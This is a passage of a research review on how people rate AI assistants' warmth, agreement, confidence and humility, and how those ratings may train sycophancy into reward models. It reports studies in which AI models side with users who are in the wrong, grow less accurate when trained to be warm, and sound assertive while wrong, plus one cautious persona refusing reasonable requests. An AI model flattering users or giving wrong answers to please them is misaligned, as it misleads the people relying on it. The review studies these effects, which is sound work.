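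In an earlier experiment by Bertram Malle and others, which Hidalgo and colleagues describe, a runaway train in a mine was about to kill four miners, and a repairman or a robot could divert it towards one. People blamed the repairman for diverting the train and the robot for not diverting it. This may not conflict with Myers and Everett's results, because the one miner's death is a side effect, and their participants also favored utilitarian advisers when the harm was a side effect. The difference between repairman and robot may also be smaller than in the first experiment. When Hidalgo and colleagues repeated it with 200 people, they found only a slight difference that could have been chance.

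In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett found that participants expected an AI to be more moral when its description made it sound more intelligent, though still no more moral than a human. An assistant that sounds like an expert could therefore seem to have better character as well as greater competence.

A warm manner may help an AI assistant more when the stakes are low, as in a quarrel at work, than when they are high, as in a possible overdose. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes an experiment in which warm and competent chatbots gave moral advice. When little was at stake, participants tended to trust the warm chatbot more and to take its warmth as a sign of good intentions. In severe dilemmas, they attributed more moral agency and emotional capacity to the competent chatbot, particularly when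 it recommended a utilitarian trade-off.

### Warm words with an AI label

Warm wording takes almost no effort to produce with AI, so it should be a weaker sign of character. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people give such wording less weight. Participants read a message and judged its human sender. Some versions of the message carried the label "parts of this message were written with the help of AI".

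In the first study, 119 people read a message from John about a neighborhood event that had gone badly, in which he either apologized or blamed the reader. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how likely a warm person, and then a cold person, would be to communicate as John did. Dividing the first rating by the sum of the two gives a score for how strongly the message points to warmth. If someone answers 9 for a warm person and 3 for a cold one, the score is 0.75. A score of 0.5 means the message does not help tell warm people from cold ones.

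Adding the label lowered the apology's average from 0.75 to 0.50 and raised the blame's from 0.39 to 0.50. In effect, participants learned nothing about John's warmth from either message once an AI had helped.

A second study asked 280 people to rate John's warmth from 1 to 7. The AI label lowered his rating from 5.59 to 4.76 when he thanked the reader and from 5.83 to 4.75 when he apologized, but made no significant difference when he bragged or blamed. Khadpe and colleagues conclude that AI labels weaken a message's effect on the sender's reputation, good or bad. The evidence that they weaken bad effects is less strong, since the improvement for blame could have been chance in both studies. But if people disliked senders who used AI, the label should also have lowered John's ratings when he bragged and blamed.

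Raters know that an AI wrote everything they compare, so every response effectively carries the label. If they discount wording as John's readers did, sympathy and humility should help an assistant much less than they would help a human adviser. However, John's readers were judging a man who might not have chosen his own words. When participants explained why he had used AI, they most often suggested that he needed help expressing himself. An assistant isn't writing on behalf of a separate sender, so a rater may treat the wording as the assistant's own.

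### Choosing a partner

Participants had nothing to lose when they judged John, but McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, put money at stake in a game called Coins. A person and an AI player move around a small room collecting coins in two colors, with one color assigned to each player. In the original version, a player earns a point for every coin collected, but the other player loses two points if the coin was their color. Selfish players take every coin they can, while considerate ones leave the other player's coins alone.

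The researchers trained selfish and considerate AI players and made a clumsy version of each by overriding about half of its moves. The game had no conversation, so participants could form impressions only from the AI players' actions. After each one-minute round, participants rated how warm, well-intentioned, competent and intelligent their partner was.

In the first two studies, with 101 and 99 people, participants compared the partners they had played with. In the third, each of 301 people played one round and then chose whether to play the next with the same partner or alone. In all three studies, impressions of warmth and competence predicted these preferences better than the participant's own score did. In the third study, the model based on impressions had a fit of 0.24, compared with 0.10 for the model based on the score. Impressions also improved predictions that already took the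 score into account.

Perceived warmth had the largest effect, with a one-unit increase roughly doubling the odds that a participant would keep the partner. In the first two studies, people preferred partners who seemed less competent, but competence had no significant effect in the third. McKee and colleagues did not expect this preference and leave the reason open. One possibility is that a skilled selfish player is better at taking other people's coins.

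People can evidently feel strongly about a machine's apparent motives. One participant wrote of feeling "anger and hatred towards this green character", while knowing it was a program. But a one-minute score also depends on luck and the participant's skill, so it only roughly measures how the partner behaved. Impressions of warmth may have predicted choices partly because they reflected that behavior more accurately than the score did. Participants also rated their partners after playing, so some may have called a partner warm because they had enjoyed the round.

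The game is therefore stronger evidence that people infer character from conduct than that they like displays of character. Participants thought a partner who left their coins alone was worth having again, and nothing the partner said could create that impression.

### When raters should infer character

Raters are most likely to infer character when they do not know the outcome. Hidalgo's participants knew it and judged machines largely by the harm done. Myers and Everett's participants saw only the adviser's reasoning, which affected how much they trusted the adviser. Raters are closer to Hidalgo's participants when they can check the answer, and to Myers and Everett's when they cannot.

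The inference should also be stronger when an assistant seems to have a mind of its own, as a companion may after a long conversation, and when the person is choosing something to rely on again. It should be weaker for a single tool-like answer and for phrases people expect from every AI. Even when people do infer character, the studies of virtue and of moral advice suggest that the effect is smaller for an AI than for a human.

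These studies all concern judgments of an agent, but a rater usually has to judge a text. In the stories, participants learned who had acted and what the agent had done. In a typical comparison, the rater chooses the better of two AI responses, often from the same AI. People can judge a text separately from its author. Khadpe and colleagues cite studies in which arguments persuaded readers equally well whether they were labeled as written by an AI or by a human, although readers trusted the AI less. A rater could likewise doubt that an assistant cares about anyone and still prefer the sympathetic answer, because it is more pleasant to read or because it is what a caring person would have written.

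The reward model gets the same data whatever reasons raters had for their choices. If they consistently choose the sympathetic answer, the model can learn to score sympathy highly, even when none of them believed the assistant had a character.

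## How warmth and agreement affect ratings

A sympathetic answer usually does several things at once, and a rater who prefers it may care about only one of them. Suppose the person with the toothache writes, "I'm so fed up with this. Surely twelve tablets a day is fine?" An assistant can reply in a friendly, informal tone, validate the person's feelings by saying that anybody would be fed up after a week of toothache, and agree that twelve is fine. Only the agreement puts the liver at risk, so a good nurse might well be friendly and understanding and still say no.

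Researchers often call both warmth and agreement sycophancy, although people can tell them apart. In an experiment from *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated chatbots with high or low sycophancy. Ratings of the two kinds differed by 2.17 standard deviations on uncritical agreement and 1.85 on obsequiousness, but only 0.46 on excitement.

Validation and agreement are harder to separate when people ask about their own conduct. If a user says "I think I did something wrong" and the assistant replies "You did what's right for you," it validates the user while disagreeing with what they said.

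### Taking the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied this kind of support in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. They had already tested 11 AI models on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault. Forum users had judged all of these posters to be at fault, but the models sided with the posters 51% of the time on average.

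In two of the experiments, participants imagined being the poster in one of four such quarrels and read a single reply. In the sycophantic replies, OpenAI's GPT-4o took the poster's side. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite each reply to say that the poster was in the wrong, using the human commenters' arguments but keeping its own style. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers gave the model hidden instructions to treat the user's actions as either "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or the reverse (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint).

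Participants then rated two kinds of trust in the adviser. Performance trust covers whether the adviser is dependable, capable, consistent and meticulous. Moral trust covers whether it is moral, truthful, considerate and genuine, and whether it has integrity and goodwill. Moral trust is in effect a rating of character, so it shows whether agreement changes people's opinion of the adviser as well as of the answer.

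The table gives the estimated effect of a sycophantic reply compared with a disapproving one. The trust scales run from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Imagined quarrel, style varied (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, source varied (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Performance trust | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Moral trust | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
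| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants liked the sycophantic adviser better on every measure, but it left them less willing to repair the relationship. Their agreement that they should apologize, do something to improve matters or change something about themselves fell by 28%, 21% and 10% in the three experiments. When participants wrote a message to the other person in the quarrel, about 75% of those who had received disapproval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support.

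Some participants described the sycophantic model as "objective", "fair" or "honest". *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) mentions earlier work in which people similarly rated sycophantic models as less biased.

The main weakness of these experiments is the lack of a neutral condition. An adviser either endorsed what the participant had done or condemned it, so the difference in ratings may come from people disliking condemnation as much as from people liking support. The researchers considered neutral replies but found that people often read them as approval. The third experiment also didn't establish who was at fault, so some of the participants who felt less need to apologize may have been right.

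*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) includes a neutral AI, which presents several perspectives without taking a side. The harm it reports is to people's relationships with other people.

### What a friendly tone adds

To test tone, Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite every reply in the first experiment to sound like a close friend while keeping the content the same. The friendly versions had no significant effect on how right participants felt or on their willingness to repair the quarrel. They also didn't raise ratings of quality, performance trust or likelihood of returning.

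The exception was moral trust, where tone and sycophancy interacted, with an estimate of −0.57. Combined with the 0.61 in the table, this suggests that taking the user's side increased moral trust when the tone was neutral but hardly did so when the tone was friendly. One possible reason is that friendly disagreement seems well-intentioned, while friendly agreement may make people suspect an ulterior motive. The interaction was only just significant, so this reading is tentative.

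*Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025) also found that the effect of agreement depended on whether the chatbot gave compliments. Its 224 participants discussed driverless cars with a chatbot that was either complimentary or neutral, and that either moved towards the participant's opinion or kept to a balanced position. People found the neutral chatbot more authentic and trusted it more when it moved towards their view, but found the complimentary one less authentic and trusted it less when it did the same. Compliments could also help, because they made the chatbot seem more like a social presence, which tended to raise trust.

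An assistant's manner can also make it seem warmer without clearly increasing trust. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026), 1,000 people in the United Kingdom spent a few minutes talking with an OpenAI model about a topic such as space exploration or taxes on the rich. The researchers instructed the model to be extroverted or introverted, and to argue for or against the proposal. On five-point scales, participants rated the extroverted version as warmer (3.42 against 3.03), but its advantages in competence (3.90 against 3.82) and trust (3.42 against 3.37) could have been due to chance. Sharing the participant's opinion raised all three ratings, as well as those for persuasiveness and satisfaction.

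Ratings of persuasiveness were also misleading. Participants rated the assistant as more persuasive when it agreed with them, but they changed their minds more after talking to one that disagreed.

Much less is known about the effect of validating feelings by itself. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) comes closest to testing it, using replies that range from critical through neutral and affirmative to "hyper-sycophantic". Trust and perceived competence rose from the critical replies to the neutral or affirmative ones, then fell once the validation became sycophantic. Whether strong validation seemed warm depended on the context, and in emotional situations people could take it as support. But agreement changes along with validation on this scale. To isolate the effect of validation, an experiment would have to compare two replies that both say twelve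 tablets is too many, only one of which acknowledges that a week of toothache is miserable.

### The accurate assistant that people liked less

Cheng's participants mostly had no fact to check, but Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured both how accurate an assistant was and how much people liked it. They gave one model, GPT-5.4-mini, four personas by changing its standing instructions. The objective persona put accuracy first and held its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. The soft-sycophantic persona looked for merit in the user's views and disagreed gently. The hard-sycophantic persona agreed with the user even when that meant getting the facts wrong. The baseline had no instructions about persona.

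The researchers first tested the personas on general-knowledge questions that didn't include a user's opinion. They then used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people may get wrong because of common misconceptions, and had a simulated user repeatedly argue for a wrong answer.

| Persona | General knowledge | Accuracy under pressure | Improvement in participants' writing (scale of 0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
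| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | 0.34 |
| Baseline | 54.3% | 59.6% | 0.29 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | 0.32 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | 0.24 |

The personas knew about equally much, but they differed enormously in whether they stuck to what they knew.

In the first user study, 200 people each discussed three policy proposals, such as a four-day working week, with one of the personas. On five-point scales, the objective persona scored 3.66 for respect, although its instructions told it to remain respectful, while the hard-sycophantic persona scored 4.47. The objective persona scored 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the baseline. After statistical adjustment, it scored below all three other personas on respect and satisfaction, and below the baseline on trust.

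The accuracy scores and ratings are weaker evidence than they seem that people prefer inaccuracy. The scores come from factual questions and the ratings from policy debates with no agreed answer, so no participant chose a wrong answer over a right one. Naveed and Fain point this out and add that their instructions changed tone and agreement together. The objective persona may therefore have lost points for disagreeing or for sounding cold.

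Neither sycophantic persona scored significantly higher than the baseline on respect, satisfaction or trust. The baseline already sided with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time on three sets of opinion questions, where a neutral model would do so 50% of the time. People seem to penalize an assistant for falling below a certain level of agreeableness, but these ratings show no sign that they reward it for exceeding that level. Making this baseline more flattering would have greatly reduced its accuracy without significantly raising its ratings.

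In the second study, 198 other people drafted two emails and revised them after feedback from one of the personas. Those who got feedback from the objective persona added about 15 words to each draft, compared with 7 to 9 for the others. An AI grader that did not know which persona had helped found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails. The objective persona's honesty therefore had no measurable benefit in this task, though there is little to improve in a short complaint about headphones.

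### What training for warmth costs

None of these experiments involved training a model. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models, including GPT-4o, to test whether a warmer manner would change what the models said. They first had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 responses from real ChatGPT conversations to be warmer while keeping their meaning and facts. They then trained each model to imitate the rewritten responses and compared it with its original version.

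The warm models made more mistakes than the originals on every test. Their error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, and it grew to 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. When the user stated a wrong belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'.

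Agreement can't be the whole explanation, since the 7.4 points come from questions in which the user expressed no opinion. When asked who had resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000, one warm model apologized for an earlier mix-up that hadn't happened, told the user "You're absolutely right" although the user hadn't suggested anybody, and named John Swinney instead of Alex Salmond.

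The researchers checked several other explanations:

- The training might have damaged the models in general. But on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics the warm models did about as well as the originals, apart from the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often.
- The warm models wrote shorter answers, 734 characters on average against 877. Adjusting for length only reduced the increase in errors from 7.4 points to 7.0.
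- Any retraining on rewritten text might cause errors. To test this, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with changes ranging from 3 points more errors to 13 points fewer.
- The effect might be peculiar to this method of training. When the researchers simply instructed three of the models to be warm, errors often rose too, but by less and less consistently.

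These controls make a strong case that something about the warm style causes the errors, but they don't identify which part. The earlier preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), includes the rewriting instructions, which ask for a casual, friendly tone but also for reassurance and for "acknowledging and validating their feelings". Because the training combined tone with validation, a model that learned only the casual, friendly tone might have stayed accurate.

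The experiment links warmth to more errors, but it did not test whether people prefer warm responses. The models learned by imitating warm responses that no rater had chosen over the originals. No reward model was involved, and people's ratings served only to confirm that the results seemed warmer. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models may learn the link between warmth and error from ordinary human writing, where warmth and honesty often conflict, or that raters may have rewarded warmth over correctness in the models' earlier training. They tested neither explanation. But if raters do reward warmth, a developer could get a less accurate model even if no rater ever preferred a wrong answer.

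### Agreement in the preference data

For evidence about what raters prefer, it is better to look at their choices. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, did this with 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data. For each pair, GPT-4 judged which response had more of each of 23 features, such as being truthful, empathetic or assertive, or matching the user's beliefs. The researchers then estimated how much weight each feature had in the raters' choices:

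probability that raters prefer A = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)), where *s* is the sum of weight × difference over all the features

The difference is 1 if response A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal. With no differences, *s* is 0 and the probability is 50%. If A has more of a feature with a weight of 0.24, the probability rises to 56%, which is about the largest effect any single feature had. If A matches the user's beliefs better and B is more truthful, two features with equal weights cancel out and the probability is 50%.

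Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which response raters chose, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also made raters more likely to choose a response. Together, the features predicted 71.3% of choices in held-out pairs, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

In a second test, Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. Crowdworkers then chose between a response that explained the error and one that convincingly agreed with it. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. The crowdworkers did not hold the misconception, so the sycophantic response was not agreeing with them. They also had no internet access, and the researchers had used a reward model to pick the best of 4,096 attempts at each sycophantic response.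 The test therefore shows that people who can't check a claim can fall for a well-written falsehood, but not that they enjoy flattery.

Three years later, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) returned to the question in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They point out that agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault, so they classified users' claims by whether they were valid before measuring how often raters favored agreement. An AI judge, which matched human labels about 92% of the time, graded responses from three datasets. The researchers then calculated how often raters preferred the more agreeable response minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

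In Anthropic's data, the preferred response was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena (now Arena) and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three datasets. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. For valid factual claims, for example, the gap was more than 14 points in both Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena.

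That conclusion fits Anthropic's data and Community Alignment better than Chatbot Arena. When Chatbot Arena users made a moral or interpersonal claim that was wrong, the gap was 23.4 points, the largest of any category listed. It was 3.4 points in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where annotators slightly favored the less agreeable response. Chatbot Arena's voters are ordinary users judging answers to their own questions, much like Cheng's participants, and people who are in the wrong in a quarrel may most want someone to take their side. Small average gaps may still be harmful, since training can enlarge them.

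### Agreement or character

These results fit a simpler explanation than the one about character, namely that people like being agreed with. On this view, a user who is told they were right to shout at their sister would rate the response highly because it is pleasant to hear. That pleasure would raise all their ratings, including the one for the assistant's integrity.

Raters may also favor agreement because they expect it to be correct, rather than out of vanity. Someone who is 80% sure of an opinion should give a response that shares it an 80% chance of being right, and one that contradicts it a 20% chance. If they cannot check, it is reasonable to choose the response that agrees with them. It is also reasonable to judge an assistant more competent when its answer seems right. This could account for much of what Eder and colleagues found, and for some of the agreement in the preference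 data.

The evidence on tone favors the simpler explanation. If people were looking mainly for signs of a kind character, a friendly manner should help about as much as agreement does. In Cheng's experiment, a friendly manner had almost no effect. In Eder's, it made the assistant seem warmer but didn't make people trust the assistant more.

However, liking agreement does not explain why the same agreement can backfire. Sun and Wang's complimentary chatbot shifted toward people's opinions just as the neutral one did, but people trusted it less for doing so. Participants seem to have wondered why it was agreeing and doubted its sincerity. The decline in trust at the highest levels of validation looks similar. So people do draw conclusions about an assistant's motives, at least when flattery makes those motives look doubtful. This is close to what research on human character would predict, since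 a compliment that anyone would get reveals nothing good about the person giving it.

Agreement probably raises ratings both directly, because raters enjoy it, and indirectly, by improving their impression of the assistant. Nobody has measured how much each effect contributes. In Cheng's experiments, moral trust and perceived quality rose together, but participants gave both ratings after the same reply, so either could have influenced the other. If separate annotators who did not share the user's opinion still preferred the sycophantic reply, enjoyment of agreement could not be the reason, because the reply would neither flatter them nor agree with them.

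Another way to separate the explanations is to keep the agreement the same but change what participants can infer from it about the assistant, for instance by telling half of them that the assistant sides with whoever is typing. If participants simply enjoy agreement, this should hardly change their ratings. Cheng and colleagues expect that preferences may shift once people can see the sycophancy, as they do when a confidant's support turns out to be insincere, but they leave the experiment to others.

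## How confident and humble wording affects ratings

Agreeing with a rater can sway only raters who already have an opinion. A rater who doesn't know how much paracetamol is safe needs another way to judge whether an answer is right, and one of the easiest clues to use is how confident the answer sounds.

### Why confidence passes for expertise

Price and Stone (2004) proposed that people use a confidence heuristic, assuming that a more confident adviser is right more often and knows more. In experiments by Stone and other psychologists, college students compared fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that 24 fictional stocks would rise. Two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident adviser (Wake Forest University, 2001).

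The assumption is often reasonable, since people who know a subject tend to be surer of their answers than people who are guessing. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) point out in *Cheap talk and credibility* that confidence and accuracy went together in many earlier studies, so people who followed confident advisers may have been using good information. The link was weak or absent in other studies.

Stock predictions also favor the confident adviser because a forecast on a yes-or-no question can be very close to the truth only if it sounds confident. If a stock rises, an adviser who gave it a 90% chance was closer to the truth than one who gave it 60%.

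Advisers can exploit the heuristic by overstating their confidence. *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* found in experiments that overconfidence helped advisers sell their advice, and that competing with other sellers made them more overconfident. Two AI responses in a comparison also compete to be chosen, so training on the winners could make models more overconfident too.

### When a confident speaker turns out to be wrong

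Confidence can reduce credibility once people discover an error. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, had participants compare a confident and an unconfident witness to a car accident. As the British Psychological Society describes one of the experiments, participants at first found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been mistaken about what they were doing earlier that day, participants found the unconfident one more credible. Since both had made a mistake, the reversal must come from how sure each had been.

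MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney conclude that people presume a speaker's confidence is a valid cue until they get evidence about calibration, meaning how well that confidence matches the speaker's accuracy. After that, they trust speakers who had good grounds for what they believed. People seem to learn to do this. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults discredited poorly calibrated informants, but children of five and six did not.

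Sah and colleagues tested how much the effect of an adviser's confidence depends on people seeing the adviser's errors. In their first study, 184 people, mostly students, estimated strangers' weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders. An adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body then suggested a ten-pound range and said how likely it was to be right. The stated likelihood averaged 95% for confident advisers and 30% for modest ones. Some advisers were right about all of the first five photographs and others were wrong about all five. Participants saw the true weight each time. A second study, with 377 people, repeated this and added versions in which participants got no feedback or had to pay for it.

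The table gives the average credibility ratings from participants who got free feedback.

| Adviser | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 4.00 | 4.41 |
| Modest and right | 3.67 | 4.27 |
| Modest and wrong | 2.84 | 2.98 |
| Confident and wrong | 2.23 | 2.39 |

Accuracy affected participants' ratings most. They rated accurate advisers slightly lower for modesty in the first study and not significantly lower in the second, but they rated inaccurate advisers clearly lower for confidence. If raters who have a view of the answer behave like these participants, they should disagree about responses that express flat certainty, as the research on character predicted.

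Without feedback, participants could not tell accurate advisers from inaccurate ones. They rated confident advisers higher than modest ones (3.54 versus 3.20), whether or not the advice was right. They also moved their own estimates 93% of the way to a confident adviser's, but only 60% of the way to a modest one's.

When participants had to give up one of the lottery tickets they were playing for to get feedback, they did so less often with confident advisers (an average of 0.63 times in five rounds) than with modest ones (1.58 times). Confidence therefore made the advice more persuasive and made people less likely to check it. A rater who would lose time by looking up the dose is in much the same position.

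The credibility score averages six statements, including "My advisor was competent", "I trusted my advisor" and "I liked my advisor". Participants answered them so similarly that the study can't separate an impression of ability from an impression of character.

*Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* found that people who had expressed too much confidence in words lost favor once others learned how they had actually performed, but those who had expressed it through posture, gestures and other aspects of their manner mostly did not, because they could plausibly deny having been overconfident. In text, a brisk tone or technical vocabulary may give a similar impression of confidence without adding a claim that anyone could later hold against the assistant.

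### The assertiveness experiment

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied this question in AI responses in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*. They suspected that raters judge by qualities that are easy to see, such as fluency, and neglect those that take effort to check, such as factual accuracy.

Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowdworkers mark 900 outputs, most of them from AI models, for ten kinds of error, while another group rated the same outputs from 1 to 5 for overall quality. They calculated how much each kind of error lowered the quality score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the user's request lowered it much less. Crowdworkers also marked more factual errors in responses that answered the wrong prompt, although answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false. The researchers suspect that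 annotators form a general impression and then find errors that fit it.

In the main experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions that changed the style of their responses. The instructions were to sound authoritative and persuasive, to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", to use complex language, or to use simple language. Separate groups of crowdworkers rated quality, marked errors, and rated assertiveness and complexity. The researchers also marked errors in 300 responses themselves to estimate the true number.

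The table shows the percentage of responses that each group marked as containing a factual error, leaving out refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Hosking and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |

Crowdworkers marked errors in about a fifth as many responses as the researchers did when the model was given no instruction, and in about an eleventh as many when it sounded assertive. Their counts were closest to the researchers' when the model sounded cautious. The assertive responses looked the most accurate to crowdworkers, although the researchers found no fewer errors in them than in the others.

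The crowdworkers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned £0.60 for each pair of responses, at a median rate of more than £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes looking for seven kinds of error in two responses. The experiment therefore shows what happens when raters can check facts but are rushed.

The researchers' own marks are the weakest part of the evidence. The researchers knew what they were testing, and if the 300 responses were spread evenly over the five instructions, there were only about 60 for each. The difference between 20.3% and 24.6% would then come from two or three responses, too few to establish that assertive answers contained more errors. The first experiment used the most common verdict among several annotators. If this one did the same, an error that only one annotator noticed would be missing from the crowdworkers' total.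 That could explain part of the gap between the crowdworkers and the researchers, but it less easily explains why the gap grew with assertiveness.

The cautious instruction changed the content of the answers as well as their tone. It raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues report that including the refusals does not significantly change their conclusions about errors, but the remaining answers also tended to be shorter, with fewer facts to get wrong. When a user asked how to make sloe gin, the cautious version of Cohere's Command model said it didn't know much about that and explained ordinary gin instead. A rater who marked this answer down could simply have wanted the sloe gin recipe.

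Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality, and complexity had a correlation of 0.53, where 1 would be a perfect match. The researchers note that causation could run either way, since a good answer may come across as assertive because it is good. They also asked crowdworkers how "assertive and persuasive" each response was, and people will naturally find a good response more persuasive, so the 0.68 doesn't measure how much a confident tone adds to a rating.

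### Changing only the hedge

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied how confident a model sounded while keeping its answer the same. They recorded the model's answers to multiple-choice exam questions and trivia, then had it explain each answer while saying that it was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". They also varied the length of the explanation, and the shortest version gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." Participants then estimated the probability that the answer was correct.

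The 179 participants in this experiment gave the lowest estimates when the model was "not sure", higher ones when it was "somewhat sure", and the highest when it was "sure". This held for all three models and both kinds of question. The result confirms that confident wording by itself makes an answer seem more accurate. Hosking's study could not show this because the answers changed along with the wording.

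Longer explanations raised the estimates too, but didn't help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured that ability by the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Participants scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare sentence. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), however, participants were best at accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones when responses were of medium length.

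In a separate experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations. Their estimates scored about 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same measure. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' reliability that the wording did not convey.

The researchers had assigned the hedges without regard to these probabilities, so participants who trusted the wording were relying on an uninformative cue. To simulate honest hedges, the researchers kept only the estimates from cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. These estimates tracked the truth better than participants' estimates had with ordinary explanations. Nobody in the experiment used an assistant whose hedges were consistently reliable, but the result suggests that people can make good use of hedges that reflect the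 model's confidence.

Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved participants' estimates, but it did not make the answers they chose on the exam questions more accurate. Most of them had no specialized knowledge, and when they overruled the model they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. A warning that an answer is doubtful helps most when the reader can get a better answer elsewhere, for instance by asking a pharmacist.

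### Citations and highlighted doubts

An assistant can also seem reliable by citing sources, and it can show uncertainty with color instead of words. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested both with 4,927 people in the United States. Participants read Google's AI-generated answers to nine questions on topics such as gun control and adult vaccines, and rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy each answer was. The researchers averaged these ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7.

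The effects on trust were all small. Adding links to sources raised trust by 0.09 points compared with the same answers without links, and highlighting lowered it by 0.16. Participants trusted the plain answers 0.04 points less than identical text presented as an ordinary search result, but that difference was not significant under a stricter statistical test.

Bad links raised trust about as much as good ones. In the faulty version, though, the researchers had replaced only one link in an answer, usually with a broken one, so a participant who didn't click it would still have seen mostly sound references. The result shows that the appearance of sourcing can win trust without a thorough check, but not that people will believe any citation. Raters in a hurry are also unlikely to check sources thoroughly.

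Li and Aral told participants that green highlighting meant Google Search had found similar content and orange meant it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. Orange was therefore outside evidence against a claim, and participants had good reason to trust the answer less. Li and Aral describe the colors as revealing the AI's confidence, which makes the result easy to misread.

The experiment also had no version with only green highlighting, so it can't show that signs of high confidence reduce trust. Trust was 0.34 points lower for answers with only orange highlighting than for answers with both colors. Li and Aral report that both versions reduced trust, but if participants saw the two about equally often, an average loss of 0.16 implies that nearly all of it came from the orange-only answers. In that case, participants would have been reacting to low confidence in particular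 claims, with little sign that they disliked having uncertainty pointed out.

### Four kinds of humility

Landy and Perry found that honesty was among the traits that matter most when people judge character, so a rater might be expected to reward an assistant for owning up to doubt. The results on hedging seem to contradict this, but "humility" covers several displays. A humble answer to the toothache question could do any of the following:

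- admit a limit: "I can't tell whether you have liver disease, which would lower the maximum."
- hedge the answer: "The maximum is probably eight."
- defer to the user: "You know your own body, so twelve may be fine for you."
- decline to answer: "I can't advise on doses."

Admitting a limit gives readers information they can act on, and it can suggest expertise. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers considered moderately confident advisers more expert than highly confident ones. This tendency disappeared when the situation was highly certain. An adviser who is sure of next year's share prices seems not to understand the market, but a doctor doesn't seem less expert for being sure that the heart pumps blood. Admitting uncertainty should therefore help most when a real expert would also have doubts, at least with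 reflective raters.

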